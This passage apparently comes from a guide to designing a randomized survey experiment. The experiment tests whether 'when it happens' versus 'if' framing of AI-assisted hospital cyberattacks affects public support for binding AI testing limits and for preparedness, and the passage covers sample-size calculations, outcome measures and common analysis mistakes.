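| Preparedness, "if" | If prevention fails, hospitals must be ready. The government should pay for backup systems and train staff to treat patients without computers. |
| Both together | We can make such attacks much rarer. The law should keep a new model off the market until independent testers have tried and failed to misuse it this way. If prevention fails, hospitals must be ready. The government should pay for backup systems and train staff to treat patients without computers. |

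The prevention-only version starts with a claim about response efficacy. The stronger claim, "We can stop this," would be false, because testing new models does nothing about models criminals have already downloaded. "Much rarer" is still a forecast, so whoever sends the message should be ready to defend it.

The "when" and "if" versions differ only in their opening clause, so any difference in how readers respond should come from that clause. The "if" version mentions prevention without explaining who would do it or how, so some readers may be unsure what it refers to.

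The combined version joins the prevention-only text to the "if" text without changing a word, so a researcher can see the effect of adding either half to the other. Its middle is about twice as long as in the other versions, and readers may skim it. Cutting it to match would introduce new wording and blur the comparison, so it is better to keep the extra length and record how long people spend reading.

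The last sentence gives everyone the same easy action, so self-efficacy stays the same across groups. It doesn't tell readers what to write, because asking one group to demand a testing law and another to demand hospital money would give each group the researcher's answers just before the questions.

A few people should first read the drafts aloud. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) recommends checking whether messages seem artificial, exaggerated or implausible, and this advice applies equally to messages people write themselves.

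### Five groups and four outcomes

A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of the four versions or to a control group, which reads something of similar length on another subject, such as hospital parking. All four versions mention the danger, so comparing any of them with the control measures the combined effect of the warning and the recommended action. Comparing the versions with each other is more informative.

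| Comparison | What it tests | Result that would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| "When" with "if" | Whether the wording breeds fatalism | "When" readers find attacks more inevitable and support limits less |
| Both together with prevention only | Whether adding preparedness weakens a case for prevention | Readers of both support limits less |
| "If" with the control | Whether preparedness talk alone weakens prevention | "If" readers support limits less |

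Surveys that ask whether an attack is "inevitable" invite people to use the word loosely. A better survey would ask people to estimate the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals in the next five years, first if the testing law passes and then if it doesn't. Someone who answers 80% both times thinks the law won't help, while someone who answers 30% with the law and 80% without it is worried but not fatalistic. The survey can then ask the same about a catastrophe, since people may think attacks are inevitable but disaster is avoidable.

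**Support for binding limits.** Most Americans already favour limits on AI, so a yes-or-no question leaves little room to measure a rise in support. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 for this reason. The question should also mention a drawback, such as useful new models reaching the public months later.

**Support for preparedness** needs its own question, with the same slider and a stated cost in taxes, and shouldn't be offered as an alternative to limits. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% supported the ban. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. A reassuring alternative can draw people away from a strict measure, but you can't tell from such a question whether they now like the measure less or just like the alternative more.

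To test whether participants will give up money for either cause, each gets a $1 bonus to keep, give to a group campaigning for limits on AI developers, give to a charity that helps hospitals prepare, or divide. Because participants can also keep the money, donations to both can rise together, which was impossible in the German climate experiment. Paying $10 to a randomly chosen tenth of participants would cost the same and might make the decision feel more serious.

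### How many people to ask

The test needs to be large because messages like these usually have small effects. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. Messages meant to strengthen concern about climate change moved attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. They moved support for policies, the outcome closest to support for binding limits, by only 0.01. Messages meant to sow doubt had a much larger effect, −0.29. This is a reason to take a discouraging phrase seriously, although "when it happens" is much milder than climate misinformation.

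An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore a reasonable target. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it equals five percentage points. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, called 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 is the cut-off for a 5% test and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of passing it.

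A defender of preparedness wants to show something else, that any effect is too small to matter. This takes an equivalence test, the method Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used for geoengineering. It consists of two tests, one showing that the effect is above −0.1 and the other that it is below +0.1. Both must succeed, so each needs about a 90% chance. If the true effect is zero, the number in each group is

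2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,710

or about 8,550 for all five groups. If a tenth of participants fail the attention checks, the researcher has to recruit 9,500. If the true effect is 0.03 rather than zero, it is closer to one of the limits, and each group needs about 2,500.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, which limits what such a test can settle. In the break-even calculation, where preparedness removed only 2% of the loss, a fall of about two percentage points in prevention's chance of adoption cancelled the benefit. Public support isn't the same as the chance of adoption, but ruling out a two-point change in support would take more than 10,000 people per group and over 50,000 in all, nearly as many as Vlasceanu and colleagues recruited with help from laboratories around the world. An affordable test can therefore inform arguments about recoverable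 harms, but it probably can't settle the question for someone whose main concern is extinction.

A group that can't recruit enough people for five arms should drop some of them rather than shrink them all. Comparing only "when" with "if" takes 3,420 people and answers the question about inevitability that critics raise most often.

Three comparisons on four outcomes make 12 tests. If no message had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one was significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests. One apparent effect had a *p*-value of 0.03 before correction and 0.37 after. The simplest protection is to publicly name one main comparison and one main outcome before collecting any data. The best choice is probably to compare support for binding limits between "when" and "if" readers and report everything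 else as secondary.

### Mistakes that would spoil the result

Readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". In the COVID-19 study, the fatalistic message had an estimated effect of zero. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had about 284 people, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to 0.16 standard deviations in either direction. A study of that size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations nearly four times out of five.

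To show evidence that a message had no effect, researchers can report an equivalence test or a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, telling people how many others shared their concern didn't make them more willing to change their own lifestyles. The data were 218 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, which is strong evidence for no effect.

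A message's effect on stated opinions can also be a poor guide to its effect on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to support real petitions, in two experiments with 17,950 responses. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second experiment, but the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero.

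Conversations full of facts were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. So a preparedness message could leave average support for limits unchanged while making committed supporters less likely to act, and an opinion survey wouldn't show this. Researchers should record people's views before they read the message and analyse supporters separately. The chatbots also asked people to sign, which a public notice wouldn't do, so a notice will probably have much less effect on whether people give away their $1 bonus.

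Testing an anonymous message leaves out the effect of the sender, and people may hear "when it happens" differently from a hospital than from a company that could delay its own model. Researchers can attribute the same five texts to a hospital association for half of the participants and to an AI developer for the other half. This needs no extra people if they only want the average effect of each text. Finding out whether the gap between "when" and "if" depends on the sender needs many more, because detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two senders' gaps takes four times as many people as detecting one gap of that size. The Engagious results suggest that researchers should also look at liberals and conservatives separately.

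The last common mistake is to measure a message's effect only once, right after people hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk about AI's existential risk on March 11, 2026. Such surveys can't show how long any change lasts, or separate the effect of the talk from that of answering the same questions twice. People who attend such talks are also unusual.

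Reading a message once may also not be enough to change much, as *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* suggests. American parents who read its personalised letters about the climate became more emotionally engaged, but the effects on their beliefs and actions were limited. A better test would therefore send participants the same version once a week for a month and repeat the questions at the end. If 30% drop out, the researcher needs to start with about 2,440 people in each group to finish with 1,710. The researcher should also check whether the most worried participants were the ones who left.
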